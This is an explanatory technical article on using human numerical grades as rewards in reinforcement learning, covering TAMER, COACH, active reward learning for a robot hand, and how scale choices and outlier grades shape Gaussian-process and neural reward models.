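# Human ratings as a reward signal: how the size of a grade and the choice of scale shape what a learned reward model rewards

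## What does it mean to use a human rating as a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule for the reward, which might count points in a game or metres walked without a fall. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good rule, but almost anyone can watch an attempt and tell how well it went. In learning from human ratings, a person gives some of the machine's attempts a number, a statistical model learns to predict those numbers, and the machine then adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores from the model. Researchers have used versions of this method on game-playing programs, robots and language models. The ratings set both the order of the attempts and the distances between them, and the distances can affect what the machine ends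 up doing as much as the order does.

Suppose a robot hand has to pick up a small box. It makes five attempts while sensors measure how hard its fingers press, and a person grades each attempt from 0 to 10.

| Grasp | Fingertip force | What the person sees | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 newtons | The box stays on the table | 1 |
| 2 | 4 newtons | The box lifts, then slips | 3 |
| 3 | 6 newtons | The hand holds the box, but askew | 6 |
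| 4 | 8 newtons | The hand holds the box level | 8 |
| 5 | 10 newtons | The box twists in the grip | 4 |

The robot should not simply copy the fourth grasp, because the box will lie a little differently next time, the fingers will not press with exactly 8 newtons, and there may be a better grasp that the robot has not tried. The learner needs a few more parts to turn the five numbers into behaviour.

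The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its behaviour, here the settings of its finger joints. A policy usually includes some randomness so that the robot keeps trying variations. The outcome of an attempt is the set of measured features that the learner uses, here the force alone. A reward model is a function fitted to the grades that predicts a reward for any outcome, including ungraded ones. A crude reward model would join the five points with straight lines and predict a reward of 7 for a grasp at 7 newtons and 6 for a grasp at 9.

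The same joint settings do not always lead to the same outcome, so the learner compares policies by their expected reward, which is the average of the rewards weighted by the chance of each outcome:

J(π) = Σ p(o | π) R(o)

Here π is the policy, o runs over the possible outcomes, p(o | π) is the probability that π leads to o, and R(o) is the model's predicted reward for o. Settings that give 8 newtons half the time and 10 newtons the other half have an expected reward of (8 + 4)/2 = 6, while settings that reliably give 7 newtons have an expected reward of 7. The learner prefers the reliable settings, although nobody has graded a grasp at 7 newtons and the other settings sometimes produce the best grasp in the table.

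### The learning loop

Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues describe this arrangement in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, where a real robot hand learned to grasp from grades between −1000 and 1000. In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts using joint settings drawn from its current policy, and reduces the sensor readings from each attempt to an outcome. The program then decides which attempts, if any, are worth asking the person about, and the robot repeats those for the person to grade. The program adds the new pairs of outcome and grade to the old ones and refits the reward model. Finally, it uses the model to predict the reward of every attempt in the batch, graded or not, and shifts the policy towards the settings with higher predicted rewards.

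The reward model and the policy have to be trained together. An untrained robot produces mostly bad grasps, and a reward model fitted only to those would have no data on good ones. As the policy improves, it produces better grasps for people to grade, and the new grades make the reward model more accurate on the kinds of grasps the policy now produces.

Daniel and colleagues treat each grade as the person's real judgement plus random error, and they give the policy the reward model's average prediction instead of the grade itself. A grasp that earned an 8 may therefore count as 7.4 if similar grasps earned less. The 8 also moves the predictions for similar grasps that nobody graded closer to 8.

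### A reward, a training target or a comment

The most direct way for a learner to use a person's rating is to treat it as the reward itself, like points in a game. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, cite two earlier systems that did this. Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen. The agent added the human signal to a reward from the environment and tried to maximise the total over time. Cobot, a software agent in the online world LambdaMOO, fed its users' feedback into a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Neither agent built a model to predict how its trainers would rate something new.

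Knox and Stone's framework, TAMER (short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), uses the number a human trainer gives as a training target. After each signal, the program compares that number with the one it had predicted and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. It then takes the action with the highest predicted number. TAMER does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer considers an action's longer-term effects when judging it.

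In their Tetris experiment, nine people trained the program with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. After two practice runs, the trainers' programs were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best comparable program that updated as it played but had no human trainer peaked at about 50 lines, after around 120 games. Methods that searched over whole policies reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. The human signal therefore sped up learning but did not produce the highest final score. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended the framework to tasks with much richer input.

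Knox and Stone point out that a learner that always takes the top-scoring action will follow the same policy as long as the model ranks actions as the trainer would, however wrong the predicted numbers are. But the sizes of the rewards still affect what the model learns, and can change that ranking. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large number, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer gave it one ordinary reward for this, and the robot drove forward. The reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so the correction lowered the value of staying below that of driving.

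MacGlashan and colleagues think people rate an action relative to what the learner usually does, so it is a mistake to read the number as a fixed measure of the action. To test this, they asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that ran from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. Some workers first saw the dog walk straight through the forbidden cells, others saw it take a safe detour, and others saw it take the best route. Then every dog took the safe detour. The same first step of that detour received a median rating of +24 from workers who had seen the dog cross the forbidden cells, −23.5 from those who had already seen the detour, and −18 from those who had seen the best route. The mean rating after bad behaviour was only modestly positive (9.8, with a standard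 deviation of 22.2), but it differed clearly from the means of the other two groups.

Reinforcement learning already had a name for such a quantity, the advantage of an action. It equals Q − V, where Q is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes the action now and then carries on as usual, and V is what it can expect if it just carries on as usual. A grasp worth 6 has an advantage of +1 for a robot that averages 5, and of −1 for a robot that has improved to 7. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), that treats the trainer's feedback as an advantage. It has no reward model and uses the trainer's number directly in the policy update. A positive number makes the recent action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a number further from zero makes a larger change. A small positive reward can therefore never weaken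 the behaviour it follows. COACH learned five behaviours on the wheeled robot in under two minutes each, but one of the co-authors did the training, so the trial is little evidence of how it would work with ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presents a later version that restricts the trainer to −1, 0 and 1, so the number sets only the direction of the change.

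Two of these readings apply to the grasping robot. The grades are training targets for a model, and the model's predictions then serve as the reward whose average the policy tries to maximise. The spacing of the grades matters because it affects this average.

### Order and distance

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) supplied the usual terms for what a set of numbers can express. In an ordinal scale, only the order carries meaning. His example is the hardness of minerals, where any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. In an interval scale, the differences carry meaning too. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one length can be twice another. Ordinal information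 is the order alone, while cardinal information also includes the sizes of the differences.

A rater who gives three attempts grades of 3, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 surely means that the third beat the second and the second beat the first. It is much less certain that she also means the first gap is one and a half times the second, so the grades may be only ordinal. Stevens warned that averages of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal, though he admitted that people often compute them with useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to Stevens's classification of scales itself. Whoever is right about statistics in general, the gaps between grades affect a learner's expected reward, because expected reward is an average.

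White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask raters only for ordered classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good". The fitting procedure sets the boundaries between classes on the reward scale. The reward model still contains distances, because a learner that averages needs them, but they come from the fit and its assumptions rather than from numbers the rater chose.

### Which changes of scale alter the best choice

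Take a learner with two options. Option A always yields an attempt that the rater grades 6. Option B yields an attempt graded 3 or an attempt graded 8, with equal chance. The expected reward of A is 6 and that of B is (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5, so the learner chooses A. Other raters might put the same three attempts in the same order but write different numbers:

| Grades for the poor, decent and best attempts | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B | Choice |
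|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 8 | 6 | 5.5 | A |
| 6, 12, 16 (everything doubled) | 12 | 11 | A |
| 13, 16, 18 (10 added to everything) | 16 | 15.5 | A |
| 3, 6, 20 (only the top grade changed) | 6 | 11.5 | B |

Doubling or shifting every reward does not change which policy is best. If every reward R becomes aR + b, with a greater than zero, the expected reward of every policy goes from J to aJ + b, so the policy with the largest J still ranks first. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the same question for tasks that unfold over many steps. They found one other change that always preserves the best policy, which is to give each situation a fixed value and add a bonus for moving between situations equal to the difference in their values. Any other change may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the task.

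Stretching the top of the scale is one such change. The choice flips once the best attempt earns more than 9, since a 9 only ties, with (3 + 9)/2 equal to 6. Raising the poor attempt's grade can also flip the choice. If it gets a 5 instead of a 3, B averages 6.5 against 6. But that grade cannot rise past 6 without changing the order of the attempts, so raising it alone keeps B's average below 7. The top grade has no such limit unless the scale imposes one, and a single high enough grade can outweigh any number of decent attempts.

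The size of a grade matters when an option can lead to different outcomes, or when a model blends the grades of similar attempts into one prediction. If the learner could pick its attempts with certainty, it would choose the best one whether that attempt was graded 8 or 20. A ranking of the three attempts is not enough to decide between A and B. Asking people only which of two attempts is better has the same problem, although the Bradley-Terry model tries to use how often people prefer one to the other to estimate how far apart they are.

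Adding a constant to the rewards is safe only if every attempt collects it the same number of times. A single grade for a whole grasp meets this condition, but a number for every step may not. Suppose a learner loses 1 point per step and can either reach its goal in three steps or wander about for ten. It scores -3 if it finishes and -10 if it wanders, so it finishes. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the scores become 3 and 10, and wandering is the better choice. Human trainers can produce this shift without meaning to, because they tend to give more praise than blame. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, trace a problem they call "positive circuits" to that habit. When a learner gives much weight to future rewards, it can earn more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal.

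Whether B should win when the rater writes 20 depends on what she meant. If she would rather have an even chance of a poor or superb grasp than a decent grasp every time, then a number above 9 correctly represents her preference, and a learner that gambles is doing what she wants. But she may have written 20 because the grasp surprised her, or because the form allowed it. The learner treats the 20 the same way whatever she meant, and few people grading grasps are likely to have such gambles in mind.

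## How did a robot learn to grasp from numerical grades?

In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues argued that people who teach robots should be able to answer with numbers, because a large gap between two grades can express a strong preference. They built a learner that used such grades and tested it on a real robot hand. In 2015, Daniel and colleagues added a better way to choose which attempts to show the rater.

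### The case for numbers

Researchers had already devised many formulas for the stability of a grasp, but robots did better with grasps that people had taught them by guiding the robot's hand. This kind of teaching requires someone who is good both at the task and at performing it through the robot. Some skills, such as throwing a basketball, are hard to demonstrate this way, and judging an attempt is often easier than performing one.

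Other researchers had shown people the best attempt so far and a new one, and asked which was better. Daniel and colleagues accept that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute ones, but object that each answer carries only one bit of information and gives the person no way to express a strong preference. The person would pick the new grasp whether it held the box slightly straighter than the old one or was the first ever to lift the box, and the learner would receive the same answer in both cases.

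These are two separate arguments, and only the one about strong preferences concerns the size of grades. The number of bits depends on how many levels a person can tell apart, not on the distances between them. Five ordered labels from "very bad" to "very good" can carry up to 2.3 bits per attempt without specifying any distances, so labels would address the one-bit complaint as well as numbers do. The grasping robot's scale from −1000 to 1000 has 2,001 whole-number levels, or almost 11 bits, but Daniel and colleagues themselves cite a limit of 1.6 to 3.9 bits on what people can convey about something that varies in one dimension. Most of the scale's fine detail is therefore probably wasted. It does let the rater put a superb grasp 800 points above a decent one, and the decent one only 50 points above a poor one.

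People's numerical grades are noisy, which could make them too inaccurate to serve as rewards. Daniel and colleagues think the learner should keep the grades and estimate the noise in them.

### From grades to a new grasp

For the real hand, the outcome features were the forces at the fingertips. A full recording of a movement contains far more numbers, and a model could not learn which of them matter from a handful of grades. But a rater may reward something the features do not record.

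The reward model is a Gaussian process, a regression method that predicts an outcome's reward from the grades of similar outcomes and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. It treats random error in the grades as noise with mean zero and variance s². The program estimates s² and the length scale (the distance over which one grade influences the predictions around it) by looking for the values that make the grades collected so far most probable.

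Before it has any grades, the model predicts a reward of 0 for every outcome, which is the midpoint of the robot's scale. Once it has grades, its predictions still return to 0 far from any graded outcome. It therefore predicts a higher reward for a completely unfamiliar grasp than for one graded −300, and a lower reward than for one graded 300.

The policy is a bell-shaped probability distribution over the robot's settings. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm called relative entropy policy search gives every attempt a weight that grows exponentially with its predicted reward, and fits a new distribution to the weighted attempts. The algorithm also limits how far the policy can move in one round. It measures the move with the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they come apart:

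KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p is the new distribution and q the old one. If a policy that chose two grasps equally often now chooses one of them 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. At 90%, it is about 0.37.

Daniel and colleagues chose this algorithm because the reward model can predict well only near outcomes it has data on. A policy that changes in small steps stays close to those outcomes, so the old grades remain useful.

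### Which attempts are worth a grade

A robot may make hundreds of attempts, more than anyone wants to grade. The program has to choose which ones to have graded from the attempts the robot has already made. It cannot request a grade for whatever outcome would be most informative, because the robot cannot determine which settings would produce a given set of forces.

An acquisition function scores each of these attempts by how useful a grade for it would be. Daniel and colleagues took several such functions from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the highest point of an unknown function with few measurements. One of them is the probability of improvement:

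PI(o) = Φ((μ(o) − f* − ξ) / σ(o))

In this formula, μ(o) is the predicted reward for outcome o, σ(o) is the standard deviation of the prediction, f* is the value of the best graded outcome so far, and ξ is a margin that the user sets by hand. Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve.

Suppose f* is 600 and ξ is 0. The model predicts 650 for grasp X, with a standard deviation of 50, and 500 for grasp Y, with a standard deviation of 300. X has an 84% chance of beating 600 and Y has a 37% chance, so this function picks X. Another function, expected improvement, also considers the size of the possible gain. The average gain is about 54 points for X and 76 for Y, so it picks Y. A third, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted reward, which also favours uncertain attempts.

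Daniel and colleagues used the probability of improvement function for the grasping trials because it needed the fewest grades in simulation. The choice is slightly odd for a method meant to exploit large differences in grade, since the function counts a gain of 1 point as much as a gain of 300.

After scoring the attempts, the program applies two further checks. If the attempt with the highest score already has a grade, it asks nothing more in that round. Otherwise it asks for a grade only if

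σ(o) / s > λ,

where λ is a threshold set by the user. With s equal to 20 and λ equal to 1.5, the standard deviation of the prediction has to exceed 30. This check is there because a new attempt may look like an improvement only because of noise in the grades. If the attempt passes, the rater grades it and the search starts again with the refitted model.

One very generous grade can distort this process. It raises f*, so attempts unlike the one that received the grade lose most of their chance of beating f*, and further questions will tend to be about similar attempts. That might help correct a mistaken grade, but the program would learn less about other attempts. This follows from the formula, but neither paper tested it.

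### Asking when the answer would change the policy

The probability of improvement also does not account for the policy. A grade may improve the reward model's predictions for grasps that the robot no longer tries, which wastes the rater's effort. In 2015, Daniel and colleagues proposed the expected policy divergence, a function that avoids this problem.

For each candidate attempt, the program works out the policy that it would adopt next with the grades it already has. It then supposes that the rater has given the candidate some particular grade, refits the reward model, and works out the next policy again. The KL divergence between the two policies measures how much that grade would matter. The candidate's score is the average over the grades that the rater might give:

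EPD(o) = E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here π̃ is the next policy without the extra grade and π* is the next policy with it. The program prompts for a real grade if the score reaches a threshold κ. On the simulated arm, κ was 0.02, about the size of the shift from 50% to 60% in the example above.

Trying every possible grade would take too long, so the program usually tries two, one above the predicted grade and one below it. Each differs from the prediction by one standard deviation minus the part that comes from the rater's noise, s. If the model predicts 200 with a standard deviation of 150, and s is 50, the program tries 300 and 100. It doesn't try 200 because a grade that matches the prediction wouldn't change the predictions, and therefore wouldn't change the policy.

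The two trial values reflect only the model's uncertainty, and a real rater could still give that grasp a 900. The score can therefore badly underestimate how much an exceptional grade would change the policy.

### The simulated arm

Daniel and colleagues did most of their testing on a simulated arm with five joints, which had to reach a target. The policy had 100 adjustable numbers. They used a task with a known reward so that they could check the learner's progress:

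R = 1000 − 100 × (distance from the target)

A program simulated the rater by computing this reward and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20, equivalent to misjudging the distance by 0.2. The reward model received the five joint angles, but not the position of the arm's tip, and had to learn from the grades how the angles relate to the reward. The researchers ran each setting ten times. They also had a person grade attempts with a vertical bar on a screen, and the arm learned in much the same way.

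The acquisition functions from Bayesian optimisation led to similar final rewards but needed quite different numbers of grades. The upper confidence bound needed especially many. The probability of improvement needed the fewest and ended with a slightly lower reward than the others. Skipping the request for a grade when the top-scoring attempt already had one avoided many requests without lowering the final reward.

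The threshold λ mattered more. Performance was stable for values up to 1.3 and began to deteriorate at 2. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 cut the number of grades requested by about half, with a moderate effect on performance. When the researchers changed λ by a factor of ten, the arm failed to learn the task.

They also tested whether the learner needed the outcome features. After 50 grades, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser that tried to predict the reward directly from the 100 policy settings had not found a good solution, and the method with outcome features was doing significantly better.

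In the 2015 tests, Daniel and colleagues found that expected policy divergence reached about the same reward on the arm as the probability of improvement, with fewer grades. With expected policy divergence, the program stopped requesting grades after around 400 attempts, when the policy had settled, but with the probability of improvement it continued. When the researchers removed the extra restrictions on which attempts the program could ask about, the probability of improvement needed almost twice as many grades, while expected policy divergence needed about as many as before.

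It also did well on a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the robot had to swing it back first to build momentum. In simulation it did slightly better than the probability of improvement with less than half as many grades. On a real robot it succeeded in all three trials, using about eight grades on average. One feature for the real pendulum was its energy over the course of the movement. The researchers found the right value hard to write down by hand, but the reward model could learn it from the ratings.

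Daniel and colleagues also compared grades with demonstrations. To learn from the demonstrations, they used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. The movement had to pass through one or two given points, and the imperfect demonstrations passed within 0.1 units of a point. The table gives the average reward of the best policy after 5, 10 or 20 grades or demonstrations.

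| Task | Human input | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | Grades | 995.2 | 999.2 | 999.2 |
| One point | Demonstrations | 983 | 977.3 | 984 |
| Two points | Grades | 970.7 | 998 | 999.1 |
| Two points | Demonstrations | 994.1 | 996 | 996 |

Demonstrations clearly outperformed grades only on the harder task after five inputs, and by ten inputs grades had overtaken them. This is good evidence that a learner doesn't need demonstrations if someone will grade its attempts. However, a demonstration and a grade take different amounts of work to give, and better demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

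The simulated rater on the reaching task was also much more consistent than a person is likely to be. Its grades fell by the same amount for every unit of distance, with small errors that were equally likely to be too high or too low, and it never inflated the grade of an unusually good attempt. The simulations show that the method can learn from a few slightly noisy grades, but they provide little evidence of how well it works with a rater who exaggerates.

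### The robot hand

For the grasping trials, Daniel and colleagues used a five-fingered hand with 15 joints, mounted on a robot arm. The robot had no camera and no information about the object. It had to pick up a cardboard box measuring 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres. Metal bars inside brought the box's weight to 350 grams so that the robot could not succeed with a very unstable grasp or by crushing the box. Each trial consisted of ten rounds of 15 attempts.

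The researchers set λ to 3, although performance on the simulated arm had started to decline at 2. The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials. It asked for 6 grades in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third. Even in the third trial, the rater graded fewer than one in five attempts.

The third trial needed more grades because a joint in the robot's thumb broke. Performance had been improving quickly, but it dropped after about 80 attempts, when the hand could no longer produce the grasps that had earned good grades. The robot started grasping differently, which produced fingertip forces unlike any the rater had graded. The reward model was very uncertain about these forces, so the program requested more grades without anyone having to tell it about the broken thumb. The robot then found another grasp that worked.

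As a baseline, the researchers wrote a simple reward by hand that aimed for a certain total force across the fingers. With this reward, the robot could pick up the box reliably by the end of two trials, and in the third it succeeded in 10 of the last 15 attempts. But it did not keep the box in its original orientation, a goal of the rater's that is hard to express as a formula about forces.

The researchers then replaced the box with a wooden pestle, 18 centimetres long and thicker at one end. They gave the reward model only the six grades from the first box trial and allowed no new ones. The robot had to find different joint positions that produced similar forces, and it learned to hold the pestle reliably. This was a single trial with an object of similar size, but it shows an advantage of grading outcomes, because what the model had learned about good fingertip forces still applied when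 the joint positions changed.

### Did the size of the grades matter?

The robot learned from very few grades, but the wide scale may not be the reason. No experiment in either paper compares learning from grades with learning from comparisons, or a wide scale with a compressed one. The success could equally come from the small number of features, the careful choice of questions, or the order of the grades alone. The trials therefore do not test the argument that strong preferences help.

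The comparison with the hand-written reward does little to show whether numerical grades were needed. Daniel and colleagues themselves call that reward naive, and it ignored orientation. Its failure shows that a person's judgement can convey something a simple formula leaves out, but a person choosing the better of two grasps might have conveyed it too.

The papers do not list the individual grades either, so readers can't tell whether the raters used the far ends of the scale. To measure the robot's progress, the researchers afterwards sorted its grasps into failures (−1), stable but crooked grasps (0) and good grasps (1). These labels show that the robot improved, but not whether it improved because some grasps had earned exceptionally high grades.

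Daniel and colleagues rated the real robot's grasps themselves. They knew how the reward model worked and presumably knew roughly how a grade of 900 would affect it. A non-expert might use the scale much less consistently, and they left how well non-experts could teach the robot for future work. Such inconsistency is harder to detect with few grades. Six grades provide little data for estimating a rater's noise, especially when the program must also estimate the length scale from them.

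A direct test of whether the distances between grades help would train three learners on different versions of the same set of grades. The first would get the original numbers, the second only their order, and the third the numbers with the highest grades moved closer to the rest. If the first learner found good grasps sooner than the others, that would be evidence that the distances helped.

### Grading part of a movement

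Olsthoorn (2017), in *Segmented active reward learning*, tried a variation in which the rater grades part of an attempt. A simulated arm had to pass through a given point at a given time during an eight-second movement, which Olsthoorn divided into four segments. In one version the rater graded the whole movement. In the other the rater graded single segments, a separate Gaussian process predicted each segment's reward, and the program added the four predictions.

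Over 20 runs with a programmed rater, grading whole movements took an average of 20.5 grades, and the arm missed the point by 1.5 centimetres. Grading segments took about 40 grades, and the arm missed by 2.3 centimetres. However, 32 of those 40 grades provided initial data for the four models. After that, the segment version needed only about 8 more grades, compared with 12.5 for whole movements, and the program requested them only for the segment that contained the point. Grading parts of an attempt might therefore help in longer tasks, but it did not in this one.

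Olsthoorn also graded attempts in person, using a window that showed earlier graded attempts in the background to make new grades more accurate. A rater using such a window is partly comparing attempts, even though the learner receives only a number.

With both kinds of rater, the arm tended to approach the point from above, although a path from below would have been more elegant. The rater couldn't correct this because the features recorded only the arm's average position in each segment. Even a very high grade for a better approach would only have raised the predicted reward for that average position.

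Olsthoorn notes that the reward model's predictions can differ from the true reward without harm, because the policy update in these experiments depends only on the relative differences between attempts. Raising a single grade changes those differences. Because segment rewards are added up, one very high grade can also outweigh low grades elsewhere in the movement. A movement with segment rewards of 3, 3, 3 and 20 totals 29, which beats the 28 of a movement that earns 7 in all four segments.

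## How does one very high grade become a peak in the learned reward?

When a rater gives one grasp 900 points, the reward model also raises its predictions for similar grasps, including ones the robot has never tried. The size of this raised area depends on both the grade and the model's settings. For a Gaussian process, the kind of reward model that Daniel and colleagues used, a little algebra gives the area's exact shape. The numbers below come from applying the formulas to invented examples, not from a robot.

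### A single grade

A Gaussian process needs a rule, called a kernel, for how closely the rewards of two outcomes should agree. Daniel and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel:

k(d) = θ0² exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two outcomes, ℓ is the length scale, and θ0 is how far from zero rewards typically lie in the model before it has any grades.

The model's prediction is a sum of copies of this curve, one centred on each graded outcome. The formula for their weights appears in Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*:

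α = (K + s²I)⁻¹R

R is the list of grades, K is a table of the kernel values for every pair of graded outcomes, and s²I adds the variance of the rater's noise along the table's diagonal. With only one grade, the table shrinks to the single number θ0² + s². The prediction at distance d from the graded outcome is then

μ(d) = R × θ0²/(θ0² + s²) × exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

Suppose θ0 is 300, s is 100 and the rater gives a 900. The fraction in the middle is 90,000/100,000, so the model predicts 810 for the graded outcome, attributing the other 90 points to probable rater error. The prediction falls to 491 points (61% of the peak) one length scale away, 110 points (14%) at two and 9 points (1%) at three. If the rater were noisier, with s equal to 300, the peak would be 450.

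If the settings stay fixed, a higher grade raises the peak but doesn't change the length scale. It still widens the range of outcomes whose predicted reward exceeds that of some rival. If the robot's other good grasps have a predicted reward of 300, a grade of 900 raises the predicted reward above 300 for every outcome within 1.4 length scales of the graded one. A grade of 400 does so only within 0.6 length scales.

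The length scale can differ between features. Daniel and colleagues let the program estimate how much each feature matters, so a peak may be narrow along one finger's force and very wide along another's. A feature with an extremely long length scale has almost no effect on the prediction.

A surprising grade does not increase the model's uncertainty, because the formula for the standard deviation of a prediction uses the positions of the graded outcomes but not their grades. With the settings above, the model's uncertainty about the true reward at the graded outcome is 95 points whether the rater wrote 100 or 900. The grade can change this figure only indirectly, when the program re-estimates the settings.

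### A peak where nobody has graded anything

With two grades, the highest prediction can lie at an outcome that nobody has graded. If two outcomes one length scale apart have grades of 100 and 1,000, and there is no rater noise, the fitted curve passes through both grades but keeps rising beyond the higher-graded outcome. It peaks at about 1,077, roughly 0.3 length scales past that outcome.

From the grade of 1000 alone, the model would predict a reward of 607 for the worse outcome, which was graded 100. To match that grade, the model adds a negative curve with a height of −801 at the worse outcome. This curve also lowers the prediction at the better outcome, so the positive curve there must be 1,486 high for the total to reach 1000. Past the better outcome, on the side away from the worse one, the negative curve at first fades faster than the positive one, so the predicted reward rises above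 1000. On the far side of the worse outcome, the model predicts rewards as low as −290, although neither grade was negative.

With grades of 100 and 200, the model's highest prediction is 201, at a point less than a tenth of a length scale beyond the better outcome. For two outcomes this far apart, the curve rises above the better grade whenever the worse grade is less than 61% of it. At 61%, the model would have predicted the worse grade from the better grade alone, so the prediction needs no correction.

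Rater noise lowers the peak but doesn't remove it. With θ0 at 300 and s at 100, the highest prediction is about 913, and it still lies nearly 0.3 length scales beyond the better outcome.

The zero point of the scale matters too. Adding 10 to every reward after fitting doesn't change which policy is best, but adding 10 to every grade before fitting can change the curve, because the model pulls its predictions towards zero. Many programs subtract the average grade before fitting and add it back afterwards. With noise-free grades of 100 and 1000, this raises the highest prediction to about 1,189. With grades of 100 and 200, it raises the highest prediction from 201 to 221, so an overshoot that is tiny on one version of the scale may be noticeable on another.

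A single grade near the false peak would correct it, but the program may not request one. In the example with noise, the standard deviation of the prediction at the peak is about 156, or 1.6 times s, counting the rater's noise as Daniel and colleagues do. With the threshold of 3 from the grasping trials, that is certain enough that the program would not request a grade.

### A narrow spike or a rater's mistake?

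So far the settings have stayed fixed, but the program estimates θ0, ℓ and s by finding the values that make the grades most probable. The probability of a single grade depends only on the sum θ0² + s², so the model fits a 900 equally well as all reward or all error. The same is true of several grades for outcomes so far apart that none of the grades influences the others. The program can distinguish reward from error only when it has grades for similar outcomes.

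Suppose the rater grades five attempts, evenly spaced along one feature, and gives them 100, 100, 900, 100 and 100. If the program chooses a length scale much shorter than the gaps between attempts, the 900 becomes a narrow spike and the predictions drop to zero between attempts. If it chooses a length scale much longer than the whole range of attempts, it predicts the same reward, 162, for all five and treats the differences between the grades as noise with a standard deviation of about 358.

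These two accounts fit the five grades almost equally well but give the middle attempt very different rewards. A second grade for that attempt may show which account is right.

| Grades for the middle attempt | Its predicted reward with a very short length scale | Its predicted reward with a very long length scale | Length scale that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 900 (assuming no noise) | 162 | Long, by 1.25 to 1 |
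| 900 and 850 | 872 | 284 | Short, by 17 to 1 |
| 900 and 100 | 119 | 157 | Long, by 1.3 to 1 |

The last column compares the probability of the grades under the best settings for each length scale. With grades of 900 and 100, the data still don't determine the length scale, but both models now treat most of the 900 as noise.

Williams points out that the search for the best settings can have several solutions, which correspond to different interpretations of the data. An example in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, *Gaussian process regression (GPR) with noise-level estimation*, has two solutions, one with a long length scale and high noise and one with a short length scale and low noise. The low-noise solution fits better, but a search from an unlucky starting point can end at the other one, so it helps to run the search several times. When the two fit almost equally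 well, as with the five grades above, repeating the search won't help, and the program needs more grades.

### Neural reward models

A reward model for a language model is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts the answer's grade. It has no explicit length scale. The more similarly the network represents two answers, the more a grade for one affects the prediction for the other.

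A common way to train such a model on numerical grades is to minimise the squared difference between each grade and its prediction. An error of 900 points then counts 81 times as much as an error of 100. It also pushes the prediction toward the grade nine times as strongly, because the slope of a square grows in proportion to the error. A Gaussian process with bell-shaped noise is just as sensitive to large errors, because the logarithm of the bell curve also depends on the squared error.

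The effect of that pull depends on the network's capacity, which is roughly how complicated a function it can fit. If nine answers are graded 100 and one is graded 1000, a network that cannot tell them apart minimises its squared error by predicting the average, 190, for all ten, which nearly doubles the reward of the nine ordinary answers. A network that can distinguish the outlier may predict 1000 for it and 100 for the rest. This lowers the error but creates a peak in the learned reward, so answers that share the features the network uses to distinguish the outlier will also score highly.

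Regularisation lowers such spikes, typically by adding a penalty for large weights. If one weight w sets the height of the spike, training minimises (900 − w)² + c·w² for some constant c, which gives a height of 900/(1 + c). With c equal to 1/9, the spike is 810 points high, as in the Gaussian process above. The constant c plays the same role here as the ratio of s² to θ0² does there.

Repeated passes through the data bring the learned reward closer to an isolated high grade. Suppose each pass closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and the grade. A gap of 900 shrinks to 810 after one pass, 314 after ten and about 5 after fifty. Stopping early therefore leaves the peak lower. The 2026 reward-modelling paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports only one or two passes. Small networks trained on top of a fixed language model are often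 trained for many more.

Evidence from a related field suggests that models differ in their capacity to memorise wrong labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), language models learned from automatically checked answers, with some correct answers replaced by the model's own most frequent mistake. On mathematics problems, a Llama model fitted the corrupted answers nearly as fast as the clean ones. These experiments trained policies directly, without a learned reward model, so they show only that some language models can fit bad labels easily.

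### Limiting the pull of an outlier

A robust loss is a measure of error that gives outliers less influence. The Huber loss equals r²/2 for an error r up to some threshold δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) for larger errors. Beyond the threshold, the loss keeps growing with the error, but its slope stays constant, so a larger error has no more influence on the prediction. If the network that cannot tell the ten answers apart is trained with this loss and δ equal to 100, it predicts 111 for all of them instead of 190.

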